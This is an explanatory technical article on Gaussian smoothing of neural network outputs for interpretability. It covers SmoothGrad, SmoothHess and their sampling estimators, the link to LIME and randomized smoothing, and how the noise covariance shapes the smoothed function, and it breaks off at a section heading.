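# Gaussian smoothing of neural network functions for interpretability and sensitivity analysis

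## What it means to smooth a network's function

Gaussian smoothing is a technique for studying how a trained neural network responds to small changes in its input. It replaces the network's output at a given input with the average output over many copies of that input, each with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise added. The averaged function stays close to the original when the noise is small, and it has well-behaved first and second derivatives even where the original has kinks. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why a network produces a particular output, use those derivatives to estimate which features matter at a given input and which pairs of features act together.

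### The network function and its derivatives

A network takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and often returns several numbers, for instance one score per class. Sensitivity analysis usually concerns one number at a time. The network function f maps x to that number, which may be a class score, a probability, a predicted quantity or the activation of a neuron inside the network.

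The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes and the other features stay put, so for a small step v,

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v.

For an image classifier, the gradient has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel and can be displayed as a picture called a sensitivity map or saliency map. It describes only how f responds to very small changes in the input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign credit to input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that a feature can change a prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because f may be flat around the input.

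The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. An off-diagonal entry, called a mixed derivative, measures how fast the effect of feature i changes as feature j changes. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ the mixed derivative is zero, since a unit of x₁ adds 3 whatever the value of x₂. For f = x₁x₂ it is 1, since the effect of x₁ is x₂. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature interaction as this mixed derivative. The idea comes partly from a measure by Friedman and Popescu, which squares the derivative and averages it over the data distribution. *SmoothHess* omits both steps, so its measure describes one input and keeps its sign. A positive value means that raising one feature increases the slope of f with respect to the other.

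### Why ReLU networks have no useful Hessian

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, u). It passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network alternates linear steps with ReLUs. Starting from g⁽⁰⁾ = x, layer l computes

f⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾g⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾, then g⁽ˡ⁾ = max(0, f⁽ˡ⁾),

with weights W⁽ˡ⁾ and biases b⁽ˡ⁾, and the final layer omits the ReLU.

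At any input, some units are on (positive) and the rest are off. As long as that on/off pattern holds, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network computes a single linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and f has this form on each. The gradient is constant inside a region but can jump at its borders, so the Hessian is zero inside every region and does not exist where the gradient jumps. Since the borders take up no volume, the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere.

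Features can interact even where the Hessian is zero. For example, the one-neuron network f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) returns 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1), so on these four points it computes a logical AND, which is a simple interaction. Its mixed second derivative is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where it is undefined. The interaction comes entirely from the kink along this line, so a derivative taken at a single point misses it.

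The gradient has a milder problem. It exists almost everywhere, but it can be erratic in a trained network. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) draw on earlier work to explain that standard training objectives don't constrain input gradients, and that these gradients come to resemble white noise as networks get deeper.

One established remedy for the missing Hessian is to replace every ReLU in the network with a smooth curve such as softplus. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of interacting features in images, still does this, but it uses a different smooth curve and reports that this gives less noisy explanations. Function smoothing keeps the ReLUs and smooths the network's output instead.

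### Convolution as an average over noisy inputs

The smoothed function is

h(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with δ drawn from N(0, Σ).

Here E denotes the average over the random noise vector δ, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which sets the size and shape of the Gaussian cloud of noisy inputs around x. The simplest choice is Σ = σ²I, which gives every feature independent noise with the same standard deviation σ. Written as an integral, the same average is

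h(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz,

where q is the density of the noise. Mathematicians call this operation the convolution of f with a Gaussian.

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives an interpretation of each formula. In the integral, h(x) is a weighted average of f over all points z, with more weight on points near x. In the expectation, h(x) is the mean output of f when noise δ is added to the input x. The substitution z = x + δ turns one formula into the other. As σ shrinks to zero, the Gaussian narrows and h approaches f.

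The function h is smooth because x appears in the integral only inside the Gaussian density q. Differentiating h with respect to x therefore means differentiating q, which has derivatives of every order. This doesn't require differentiating f, so the kinks in f don't stop h from being smooth.

Only the inputs vary in this average; the weights and biases keep their trained values. The term "Gaussian smoothing" has other uses in machine learning. *Improved Performance of Stochastic Gradients with Gaussian Smoothing* (2023), for example, averages a squared error over Gaussian noise in the weights and biases as well, to improve training. Function smoothing also differs from blurring an image. A Gaussian blur mixes neighbouring pixels within one picture, whereas function smoothing averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of the picture. This smooths f over the space of all possible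 pictures.

If f is linear, h equals f, because the noise has mean zero. If f is quadratic, h equals f plus a constant, so smoothing doesn't change the gradient or Hessian. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so h differs from f only because the noise moves some inputs across borders between linear regions. If an input is far from any border compared with the noise's typical size, smoothing barely changes the gradient there, and the smoothed Hessian is near zero.

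One method for certifying classifiers against small perturbations uses the same Gaussian averaging. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a classifier that returns the class a network most often assigns to noisy copies of an input, and proves that its answer cannot change within a computable distance of that input.

### A single ReLU

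The average output of a single ReLU has an exact formula. Let the unit's input be u + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Let φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) be the standard normal density and Φ(t) the probability that Z is less than t.

The unit is on when Z > −u/σ, which happens with probability Φ(u/σ). On those draws it outputs u + σZ, and on all others it outputs zero. The average is therefore

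h(u) = uΦ(u/σ) + σ∫ zφ(z) dz, with the integral running from −u/σ to infinity.

Since −φ(z) is an antiderivative of zφ(z), the integral equals φ(u/σ), and

h(u) = uΦ(u/σ) + σφ(u/σ).

Differentiating gives Φ(u/σ) + (u/σ)φ(u/σ) − (u/σ)φ(u/σ). The last two terms cancel, which leaves

h′(u) = Φ(u/σ) and h″(u) = φ(u/σ)/σ.

The slope of the smoothed ReLU is the probability that the noisy unit is on. It rises gradually from 0 to 1, whereas the original ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. With σ = 1, the values are as follows.

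| u | ReLU | Smoothed value | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.159 | 0.242 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.841 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.977 | 0.054 |

By two standard deviations from the kink, the smoothed value is within 0.01 of the original.

The size of the second derivative depends heavily on σ. At the kink it is 0.399/σ, so with σ = 0.1 it rises to 3.99, while the slope there is still 0.5. But the area under the second-derivative curve is always 1, because the slope climbs from 0 to 1, and a wider Gaussian only spreads that climb over a longer interval. A smoothed second derivative is therefore hard to interpret without knowing σ.

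The slope of the smoothed ReLU is the average of the ordinary ReLU's slopes over the noise, which are 1 on a fraction Φ(u/σ) of the draws and 0 on the rest. The second derivative cannot be computed the same way. The ReLU's second derivative is zero at every draw, apart from a kink that the noise hits with probability zero, so averaging gives zero, whereas the correct value at u = 0 and σ = 1 is 0.399. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* explains that the ReLU's slope is itself a step function, and one cannot swap averaging and differentiation for a function that jumps. Torop and colleagues designed SmoothHess to avoid this problem by estimating the Hessian of h from gradients alone.

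### A neuron with many inputs

A neuron in the first layer computes max(0, w·x + b), with a weight vector w and a bias b. Add noise δ to the input, and the quantity inside the ReLU becomes (w·x + b) + w·δ. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so w·δ has mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. The many-dimensional problem thus reduces to the one-dimensional one, with u = w·x + b and a smoothing width

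s = √(wᵀΣw).

The smoothed neuron is uΦ(u/s) + sφ(u/s). By the chain rule its gradient is wΦ(u/s), and its Hessian is

wwᵀ φ((w·x + b)/s)/s.

The entry for features i and j is wᵢwⱼ times a positive number that is largest when x lies on the kink and shrinks as x moves away from it. Two features interact positively if their weights have the same sign and negatively if the signs are opposite. A feature with zero weight does not interact with any other feature.

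With isotropic noise, the width s is σ times the length of w, so the same σ smooths a neuron with large weights over a wider range of u than one with small weights. Only noise along w contributes to s, because a perturbation at right angles to w leaves w·x unchanged.

For the AND network above, w = (1, 1) and b = −1. With σ = 0.5, the width is s = 0.707. The smoothed mixed derivative is 0.564 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the kink. It is 0.208 at (1, 1), where the unsmoothed network has a Hessian of zero. At (3, 3) it is zero to ten decimal places, because almost none of the noisy copies of the input switch the unit off. The smoothed Hessian therefore shows the interaction at inputs near the kink, but not at inputs so far away that the noise rarely crosses it.

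In some noise models, the smoothing width also depends on the input. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking* (2026), the noise multiplies each feature, so features with larger values receive larger perturbations. The smoothing width is κ‖w ⊙ x‖, where κ is the noise level and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. This is the formula for s with the covariance entries set to κ²xᵢ². The paper's convergence theorem uses a simpler curve, uΦ(u/s), which drops the second term. The two curves differ mainly near u = 0, and at u = 0 the dropped term is the entire value. The Hessian above does not apply to this noise model, because the shape of the noise distribution changes with x.

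A network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of such neurons. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the network's smoothed Hessian is the same weighted sum of the neurons' smoothed Hessians. The calculation above does not apply to units in a second hidden layer, because they receive sums of rectified Gaussian variables, which are not Gaussian. For deep networks, one has to estimate h and its derivatives by sampling.

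### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), a short paper from Google, made averaging over noisy inputs a popular interpretability tool. Sensitivity maps tend to highlight the object in a picture, but a familiar complaint is that they also highlight scattered pixels that look random to a person. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that these pixels might matter to the network, but they conjectured that the partial derivatives fluctuate sharply at small scales, so the gradient at a single point poorly summarises its neighbourhood.

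To illustrate the fluctuation, they took an image x, drew a single noise vector ε with standard deviation 0.01, and moved along the line x + tε as t went from 0 to 1. The two ends of the line look identical to a human, and the network classified every image in between correctly. They recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient, to check that any swings were large relative to the rest of the map. The derivatives changed significantly over this tiny distance. Because they tested only one pixel along one line, the result shows that such fluctuation occurs but doesn't measure how common it is.

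Their remedy was to add Gaussian noise to the image n times, compute the gradient map for each noisy copy, and average the n maps. This requires n gradient computations and no change to the network. They gave the noise level as σ divided by the range of pixel values, so for pixels from 0 to 255, a level of 10% means a standard deviation of 25.5. On Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet competition data of 2013, levels of 10% to 20% seemed to them to balance sharpness against the structure of the original image, although the best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 samples. Such settings were still in use in 2026, when Myana and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 samples as a comparison method.

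The evidence was mainly visual, as the paper acknowledged, because there was no ground truth for what a correct map looks like. The paper reports that, in a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than raw gradients and than maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a path from a blank input to the image. Guided Backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass backwards through the ReLUs, gave sharper maps for some images but failed on others, especially those with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. Adding noise during training also made the maps cleaner, and this effect seemed to add to that of averaging afterwards. The paper also includes a smaller set of trials on a network for handwritten digits.

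A cleaner picture is weak evidence about the network, since averaging makes almost any noisy image look cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues left open the possibility that the sharpening had another cause, such as noise affecting some textures differently from others. Later work strengthened the case for the method by showing that the average computes the exact gradient of the smoothed function h.

That identity holds only for the signed average. Many implementations take the absolute value of each noisy gradient before averaging, and Sarpong and Commey show that the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, if a derivative is +1 on half of the noisy copies and −1 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and h is flat in that direction, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

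## Computing the smoothed gradient and Hessian

The average gradient that SmoothGrad computes is the gradient of the smoothed function h. A similar average, which multiplies each gradient by the noise vector added to the input, gives the Hessian of h. Both require only ordinary gradients of the unmodified network.

These results hold when f is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant L limits how fast f can change: |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖ for any two inputs a and b. Torop and colleagues note that the outputs and internal neurons of a ReLU network are Lipschitz, and so are the softmax probabilities that a classifier computes from its class scores.

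### The gradient of h is the average gradient

Let e be the unit vector for feature i and t a small step. Because h is an average,

[h(x + te) − h(x)]/t = E[(f(x + δ + te) − f(x + δ))/t].

As t shrinks to zero, the quotient on the right approaches ∂f/∂xᵢ at the noisy input x + δ. The only exceptions are noisy inputs that land on a border between linear regions, which happens with probability zero. The quotient also never exceeds L in size. Under these conditions a standard theorem (dominated convergence) lets one take the limit inside the average, so

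∇h(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)].

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this identity for isotropic noise, but the argument works for any Σ. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) extends it to other smoothing kernels. It also allows samples to come from a distribution other than the kernel, as long as each gradient is reweighted to compensate. The kernel then determines the value the average converges to, and the sampling distribution affects only how fast it converges.

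The identity can fail for functions with jumps, such as the slope of a ReLU. For the step function that is 1 for u > 0 and 0 otherwise, the average slope is zero, but the smoothed function h(u) = Φ(u/σ) has the positive slope φ(u/σ)/σ. The proof fails because the difference quotient across the jump grows without limit as t shrinks.

### Stein's lemma

One can also differentiate the Gaussian density q in the integral for h and leave f alone. The gradient of q(z − x) with respect to x is Σ⁻¹(z − x)q(z − x), so

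∇h(x) = E[Σ⁻¹δ f(x + δ)].

Setting the two expressions for ∇h equal gives Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein:

E[Σ⁻¹δ f(x + δ)] = E[∇f(x + δ)].

The left-hand side needs only the network's outputs, so it works for a model that users can query but not differentiate. It also gives the correct slope of h for the step function above.

The drawback of the output formula is extra sampling noise. Suppose f has one input and always returns the constant c. Its gradient is zero everywhere, so the gradient formula gives the exact answer from a single sample. The output formula averages terms of the form cδ/σ², which have mean zero but standard deviation |c|/σ. Subtracting f(x) from every output removes the noise in this example, and it never changes the expected result because δ has mean zero.

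### The best linear fit and the link to LIME

The smoothed gradient is also the slope of a regression. Suppose we approximate f over the Gaussian cloud by a linear function a + g·δ, and choose the number a and the vector g to minimise

E[(f(x + δ) − a − g·δ)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = E[f(x + δ)] = h(x). Doing the same for g gives E[δ f(x + δ)] = Σg, because E[δδᵀ] = Σ. So g = Σ⁻¹E[δ f(x + δ)], which is ∇h(x) by the formula above.

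For a ReLU with the cloud centred on its kink, the line with the smallest mean-squared error over the cloud is 0.399σ + 0.5δ. At the kink, this line gives 0.399σ, while the ReLU outputs zero. Its slope is 0.5, while the ReLU's is 0 on one side and 1 on the other.

LIME, a widely used explanation method from 2016, also fits a simple model to a network's outputs on perturbed inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari et al., 2021) proved that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME have the same expected output. Both converge to Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where a is a random input drawn from N(x, Σ).

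The variant, called C-LIME, uses continuous features, whereas LIME's default implementation sorts feature values into bins. It draws perturbations from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad and gives every sample equal weight, instead of weighting samples by their distance from x as LIME does. It fits a linear model by plain least squares, with no complexity penalty or preliminary feature selection. Because of these differences, the theorem doesn't imply that a standard LIME explanation will match a SmoothGrad map.

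The theorem also needs an unstated condition on f. SmoothGrad matches the slope of the best linear fit when f is Lipschitz, but the two can differ when a model outputs a hard class label. For the step function, for example, SmoothGrad returns zero, while the best linear fit at u = 0 has slope 0.399/σ.

Agarwal and colleagues show that SmoothGrad comes within ε of its expected value, with failure probability at most γ, when the number of samples is proportional to (L/ε)² log(d/γ). Their bound for C-LIME grows with d log(d/γ), so it is much larger for inputs with many features. In their experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than these bounds, and SmoothGrad converged faster. Smaller noise also sped up convergence, although the C-LIME bound becomes very large as σ approaches zero, which suggests that the bound is loose for small σ.

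### The Hessian of h

Averaging the Hessians of a ReLU network gives zero for any choice of Σ, just as it does for a single ReLU. Finding the Hessian of h requires differentiating the Gaussian density again.

Start from the gradient identity, written as an integral:

∇h(x) = ∫ ∇f(z) q(z − x) dz.

The gradient ∇f(z) jumps at the borders, but it is bounded and does not depend on x. Differentiating therefore acts only on q, as it did in Stein's lemma, and gives

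∇²h(x) = E[Σ⁻¹δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ].

The product of the column Σ⁻¹δ and the row ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ is a d × d matrix. With isotropic noise, its expected entry for features i and j is

E[δᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ(x + δ)]/σ².

This is the SmoothHess identity, which Torop and colleagues proved for every Lipschitz f. Their proof differentiates q twice, which first gives a formula that uses only outputs:

∇²h(x) = E[Σ⁻¹(δδᵀ − Σ)Σ⁻¹ f(x + δ)].

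They then convert it to the gradient version with a lemma by Lin and colleagues. Earlier work had shown that E[Σ⁻¹δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ] equals the average Hessian E[∇²f(x + δ)], but only for functions with continuous gradients. For a ReLU network, the first expectation still equals the Hessian of h, but not the average Hessian.

The identity is easy to check for a single ReLU at u = 0. The slope is 1 when δ is positive and 0 when δ is negative, so the right-hand side is

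E[δ; δ > 0]/σ² = (σ/√(2π))/σ² = 1/(σ√(2π)),

where E[δ; δ > 0] means the average of δ with negative draws counted as zero. The exact formula for the smoothed ReLU has second derivative φ(0)/σ at the same point, which is the same number.

By the identity, column j of the Hessian is Σ⁻¹ times the covariance between the noise and ∂f/∂xⱼ. This is the slope of the best linear fit to ∂f/∂xⱼ over the cloud, by the least-squares argument above. With isotropic noise, a positive entry for features i and j means that ∂f/∂xⱼ tends to be higher at noisy inputs where feature i is higher.

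For the AND network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) with σ = 0.5, the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 when δ₁ + δ₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Draws with a high δ₁ are more likely to meet this condition, so the average of δ₁ times the derivative is positive, about 0.141. Dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives 0.564, which matches the exact formula for a single neuron.

### The SmoothHess algorithm

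In practice, one replaces the expectation by a sample average:

1. Draw n noise vectors δ₁, …, δₙ from N(0, Σ).
2. Run the network on each noisy input x + δₖ and backpropagate to obtain ∇f(x + δₖ).
3. Form the outer product δₖ∇f(x + δₖ)ᵀ for each sample.
4. Average the n matrices and multiply the result on the left by Σ⁻¹.
5. Add this matrix to its transpose and divide by two.

The last step makes the estimate symmetric, because the true Hessian is symmetric but an average over finitely many samples usually is not. Omitting the division by two would double every entry.

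SmoothGrad averages the same gradients from step 2, so a run of SmoothHess can also return the SmoothGrad estimate with extra computation proportional only to nd. Together, the two estimates define a quadratic approximation to h around x, which Torop and colleagues use as a local model of the original network.

They also found that reflecting the samples, so that each δ is accompanied by −δ, can make the estimate converge faster. Each pair contributes

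½Σ⁻¹δ[∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x − δ)]ᵀ.

Any part of the gradient that is the same at both points in a pair cancels. If f is linear, every pair gives exactly zero, which is the correct Hessian, whereas unpaired samples give zero only on average.

For a ReLU centred on its kink, the calculated standard error is about 15% of the true second derivative with 100 independent samples. It falls to about 11% with 50 reflected pairs, which also require 100 gradient computations.

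### Sampling error and cost

The Hessian is harder to estimate when σ is small. With isotropic noise, each sample contributes δᵢ ∂f/∂xⱼ/σ² to an entry before symmetrising. Since δᵢ has standard deviation σ, the contribution has a standard deviation of about |∂f/∂xⱼ|/σ where the gradient is nearly constant. Averaging n independent samples reduces this to |∂f/∂xⱼ|/(σ√n). For a derivative of 1 and 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.1 at σ = 0.1 and 1 at σ = 0.01. If σ shrinks by a factor of ten, keeping the error constant requires a hundred times as many samples.

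How much this matters depends on the distance to the nearest kink. At the kink of a ReLU, the second derivative of h also grows in proportion to 1/σ, so the relative error doesn't change. Away from the kink, the second derivative vanishes as σ shrinks, while the noise keeps growing. At three standard deviations from the kink, the noise in one unpaired sample is more than 200 times the true value. Reflected samples help greatly because both members of a pair usually fall in the same linear region, where their contributions cancel.

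Torop and colleagues also proved a bound on the number of samples needed for the whole matrix. Let Ĥ be the estimate and H the Hessian of h. To ensure that ‖Ĥ − H‖₂ exceeds ε with probability at most γ, it is enough to take

n ≥ (4/ε²)(C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²,

where C and c are positive constants that depend on f and Σ. The full theorem has two pairs of constants and takes the larger of the two resulting values. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the largest amount by which the error matrix can stretch a unit vector, so the bound controls all entries and their combinations at once. For fixed constants, n grows in proportion to d/ε².

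Torop and colleagues' proof handles the positive and negative parts of each sample separately. A symmetrised outer product has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative. Splitting the matrix along their eigenvectors turns each part into an outer product of a vector with itself, and sharp concentration results exist for such products. The proof applies one of these results to each part with half the allowed error and half the allowed failure probability, then adds the two bounds.

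The bound shows how the number of samples needed grows, but it can't be used to choose that number because the theorem doesn't give values for the constants. The constants also include the effect of σ, which is explicit in the calculation for a single entry. A practical alternative is to repeat the estimate with new noise and check how much the entries change.

For inputs with many features, memory is often the tighter limit. The Hessian has d² entries, and each sample requires d² multiplications in addition to the gradient computation. At four bytes per entry, the matrix takes about 2.5 megabytes for a 28 × 28 greyscale image and 38 megabytes for a 32 × 32 colour image. For a 224 × 224 colour image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, it takes about 90 gigabytes.

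Torop and colleagues suggest that one could estimate only the leading eigenvectors, though they left this to future work. The identity makes this plausible, because the product of the Hessian with any vector v is

∇²h(x)v = E[Σ⁻¹δ (∇f(x + δ)·v)].

With isotropic noise, each sample requires computing the gradient plus work proportional to d, and there is no need to store the full matrix. Setting v to the unit vector for one feature gives all of that feature's interactions.

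### How much smoothing can change the function

With isotropic noise, the Lipschitz constant limits the distance between f and h:

|h(x) − f(x)| ≤ E|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L E‖δ‖ ≤ Lσ√d.

The last step holds because the average squared length of δ is σ²d. For a 28 × 28 image and σ = 0.1, the bound is 2.8L.

This is a worst case, in which f changes at the maximum rate in every direction. A single ReLU neuron whose weight vector has length L changes in only one direction, so smoothing raises its output by at most 0.399Lσ, or 0.04L in the same example.

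The SmoothHess identity also limits how fast the gradient of h can change. For any unit vectors u and v,

uᵀ∇²h(x)v = E[(u·δ)(v·∇f(x + δ))]/σ².

The factor with the gradient is at most L in size, and u·δ is a normal variable whose average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The expression therefore never exceeds √(2/π)L/σ, or about 0.80L/σ, and

‖∇h(x) − ∇h(y)‖ ≤ 0.80(L/σ)‖x − y‖.

This bound does not depend on the number of features. No smaller constant works in general, because for f(x) = |x| the second derivative of h at zero is √(2/π)/σ. Agarwal and colleagues give the correct dependence on L and σ but use a constant of 0.5, which is too small, as this example shows.

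Wang and colleagues show that if |f| never exceeds F, the gradient of h changes at a rate of at most 2F/σ², even when f isn't Lipschitz. For probabilities, F = 1. This bound is tighter than the one based on L once σ is larger than about 2.5F/L.

Raising σ therefore makes the gradient of h steadier but allows h to move further from f. These bounds apply to the exact average, but SmoothGrad estimates it from samples. With 50 fixed noise vectors, it averages 50 shifted copies of a gradient that jumps, so the estimate still jumps, though by smaller amounts.

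### Averages of absolute gradients

Averaging absolute gradients, as many SmoothGrad implementations do, breaks the link with h. The result may not even be the gradient of any function.

Take f = x₁x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁). Averaging the absolute values gives a vector with the components

A₁ = E|x₂ + δ₂| and A₂ = E|x₁ + δ₁|.

If this vector were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of A₁ with respect to x₂ would equal the derivative of A₂ with respect to x₁, because the mixed derivatives of a smooth function are equal. With isotropic noise, these derivatives are 2Φ(x₂/σ) − 1 and 2Φ(x₁/σ) − 1. At the point (σ, 0), the first is 0 and the second is 0.683, so no such function exists.

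An average of absolute gradients can show where the output is sensitive to a feature, regardless of direction. But it can't serve as the linear part of a local model, and SmoothHess is not its derivative. Averaging the signed gradients and then taking absolute values gives an unsigned map of h.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They expanded the average gradient as a Taylor series. For one feature, with g = f′, the series is

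E[g(x + δ)] = g(x) + (σ²/2)g″(x) + (σ⁴/8)g⁗(x) + …

They observed that this consists of the original gradient plus higher-order derivatives, with no separate smoothing term, and concluded that SmoothGrad works by some means other than smoothing.

The formula is compatible with the identity ∇h = E[∇f(x + δ)], because the series as a whole performs the smoothing. Suppose the gradient is a ripple, g(x) = sin(kx), where a larger k means a faster ripple. Differentiating twice multiplies the ripple by −k², so the series becomes

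sin(kx)(1 − k²σ²/2 + k⁴σ⁴/8 − …) = exp(−k²σ²/2) sin(kx).

Gaussian smoothing removes rapid variation and preserves slow variation. A fast ripple with kσ = 3 shrinks to about 1% of its original height, while a slow one with kσ = 0.1 keeps 99.5%.

The expansion also assumes that f has several continuous derivatives. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks lack these derivatives, and appeal to results showing that networks can approximate smooth functions. But inside a linear region of a ReLU network, all derivatives of the class score above the first are zero, so the series without its remainder predicts that smoothing leaves the gradient unchanged. The actual change can be large. For example, at u = 0.5σ, a ReLU has slope 1 and its smoothed version has slope 0.691.

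Their analysis does support the weaker point that SmoothGrad depends on how the gradient varies around x, so it isn't simply a cleaner measurement of the gradient at x.

### Networks that compute the average in one pass

Sampling requires many runs of the network for each input. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, instead trained a network to return the Gaussian average in a single run. Their method, HeatSmoothing, relies on the heat equation, which describes how differences in temperature even out over time:

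∂h/∂t = (σ²/2)Δh.

Here Δh is the sum of the second derivatives of h with respect to each feature. If h starts as f at time t = 0, then at t = 1 it equals the average of f over Gaussian noise with variance σ².

The method divides this unit of time into N steps and retrains the network once per step. In the derivation for a single output, the network v for the next step minimises

E[(v(x) − fₖ(x))² + (σ²/(2N))‖∇v(x)‖²],

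where fₖ is the current network and the average runs over the training inputs. The first term keeps v close to the current network's predictions, and the second penalises steep gradients. If the training inputs are spread evenly through the input space, the minimiser satisfies

v − fₖ = (σ²/(2N))Δv,

which is one step of the heat equation.

Campbell and colleagues assume that the data are evenly spread, which is a strong assumption for images. Where the density of the data varies, the minimiser satisfies an equation with an extra term that favours directions where data are more common. They also multiplied the gradient penalty by 5 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, and by 100 on ImageNet, because the penalty was too weak early in training. According to their derivation, an exact minimiser would then have 5 or 100 times the intended noise variance. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee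 that the trained network matches h for the stated σ.

The method makes prediction faster but training slower. On CIFAR-10, retraining took five times as long as training the original network. On ImageNet, each of the five steps took about two days, and the team stopped early for lack of time. After retraining, classifying one image on a GPU took 0.008 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 0.011 seconds for ImageNet, compared with 0.040 and 0.093 seconds for randomized smoothing, the sampling method of Cohen and colleagues.

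Campbell and colleagues judged the approximation by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee that perturbations up to a given size will not change the classification. HeatSmoothing did better than the sampling methods on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is indirect evidence of how good the approximation is, because a network can resist perturbations without reproducing the Gaussian average of the original network.

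The experiments did not test derivatives, and two functions with similar values can have quite different gradients. They also used ResNets, which are ReLU networks, so the retrained network's Hessian is still zero almost everywhere. Measuring its feature interactions would again require SmoothHess or another form of smoothing.

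## How the covariance decides which nearby inputs count

SmoothGrad and SmoothHess work with any covariance Σ, but changing Σ changes the smoothed function whose derivatives they estimate. The covariance determines how far the noise spreads in each direction, and therefore which inputs the network's output is averaged over.

### Mahalanobis weighting

In the integral for h(x), the output f(z) has a weight proportional to

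exp(−½ (z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x)).

The expression (z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance between x and z, which measures how far z is from x in units of the noise's spread. With isotropic noise, it is the squared Euclidean distance divided by σ².

With two features and Σ = diag(0.04, 0.01), the noise has standard deviation 0.2 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second. A point 0.2 away from x along the first axis is one standard deviation away, so it gets exp(−½) ≈ 0.61 times the weight of x. A point the same distance away along the second axis is two standard deviations away, so it gets only exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 times the weight of x.

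When Σ is not diagonal, its eigenvectors replace the feature axes. Any covariance matrix factors as Σ = QΛQᵀ. The columns a₁, …, a_d of Q are the eigenvectors, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Λ contains the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, which are the noise variances along them. The squared Mahalanobis length of a step v is then

(a₁·v)²/λ₁ + … + (a_d·v)²/λ_d.

Points of equal weight form an ellipsoid around x, with axes along the eigenvectors and half-lengths proportional to √λᵢ.

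The effect of isotropic noise depends on the units of the features. If a length changes from metres to centimetres, the same σ covers a hundredth of the original distance. This isn't a problem for pixels, which share a scale, but in a table of ages and incomes, σ²I has no sensible meaning until the columns are rescaled. Rescaling and then adding isotropic noise is equivalent to using a diagonal Σ in the original units.

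### Correlated noise

Off-diagonal entries of Σ make the noise in two features correlated. If the correlation is ρ, both features receive positive noise with probability

¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With ρ = 0, each of the four quadrants around x contains a quarter of the noisy inputs. With ρ = 0.5, arcsin(ρ) is π/6, so the quadrant where both features rise and the one where both fall contain a third each, and the two where the features move in opposite directions contain a sixth each.

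The AND network max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows how the covariance affects an interaction. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each feature and correlation ρ between them, the smoothing width s = √(wᵀΣw) is 0.5√(2 + 2ρ). The mixed derivative of h then takes these values.

| Correlation ρ | Width s | At (0.5, 0.5), on the kink | At (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.798 | 0.108 |
| 0 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.208 |
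| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.461 | 0.237 |

Positive correlation sends the noise further across the kink. The interaction becomes weaker on the kink itself and stronger at (1, 1).

### Isotropic noise in high dimensions

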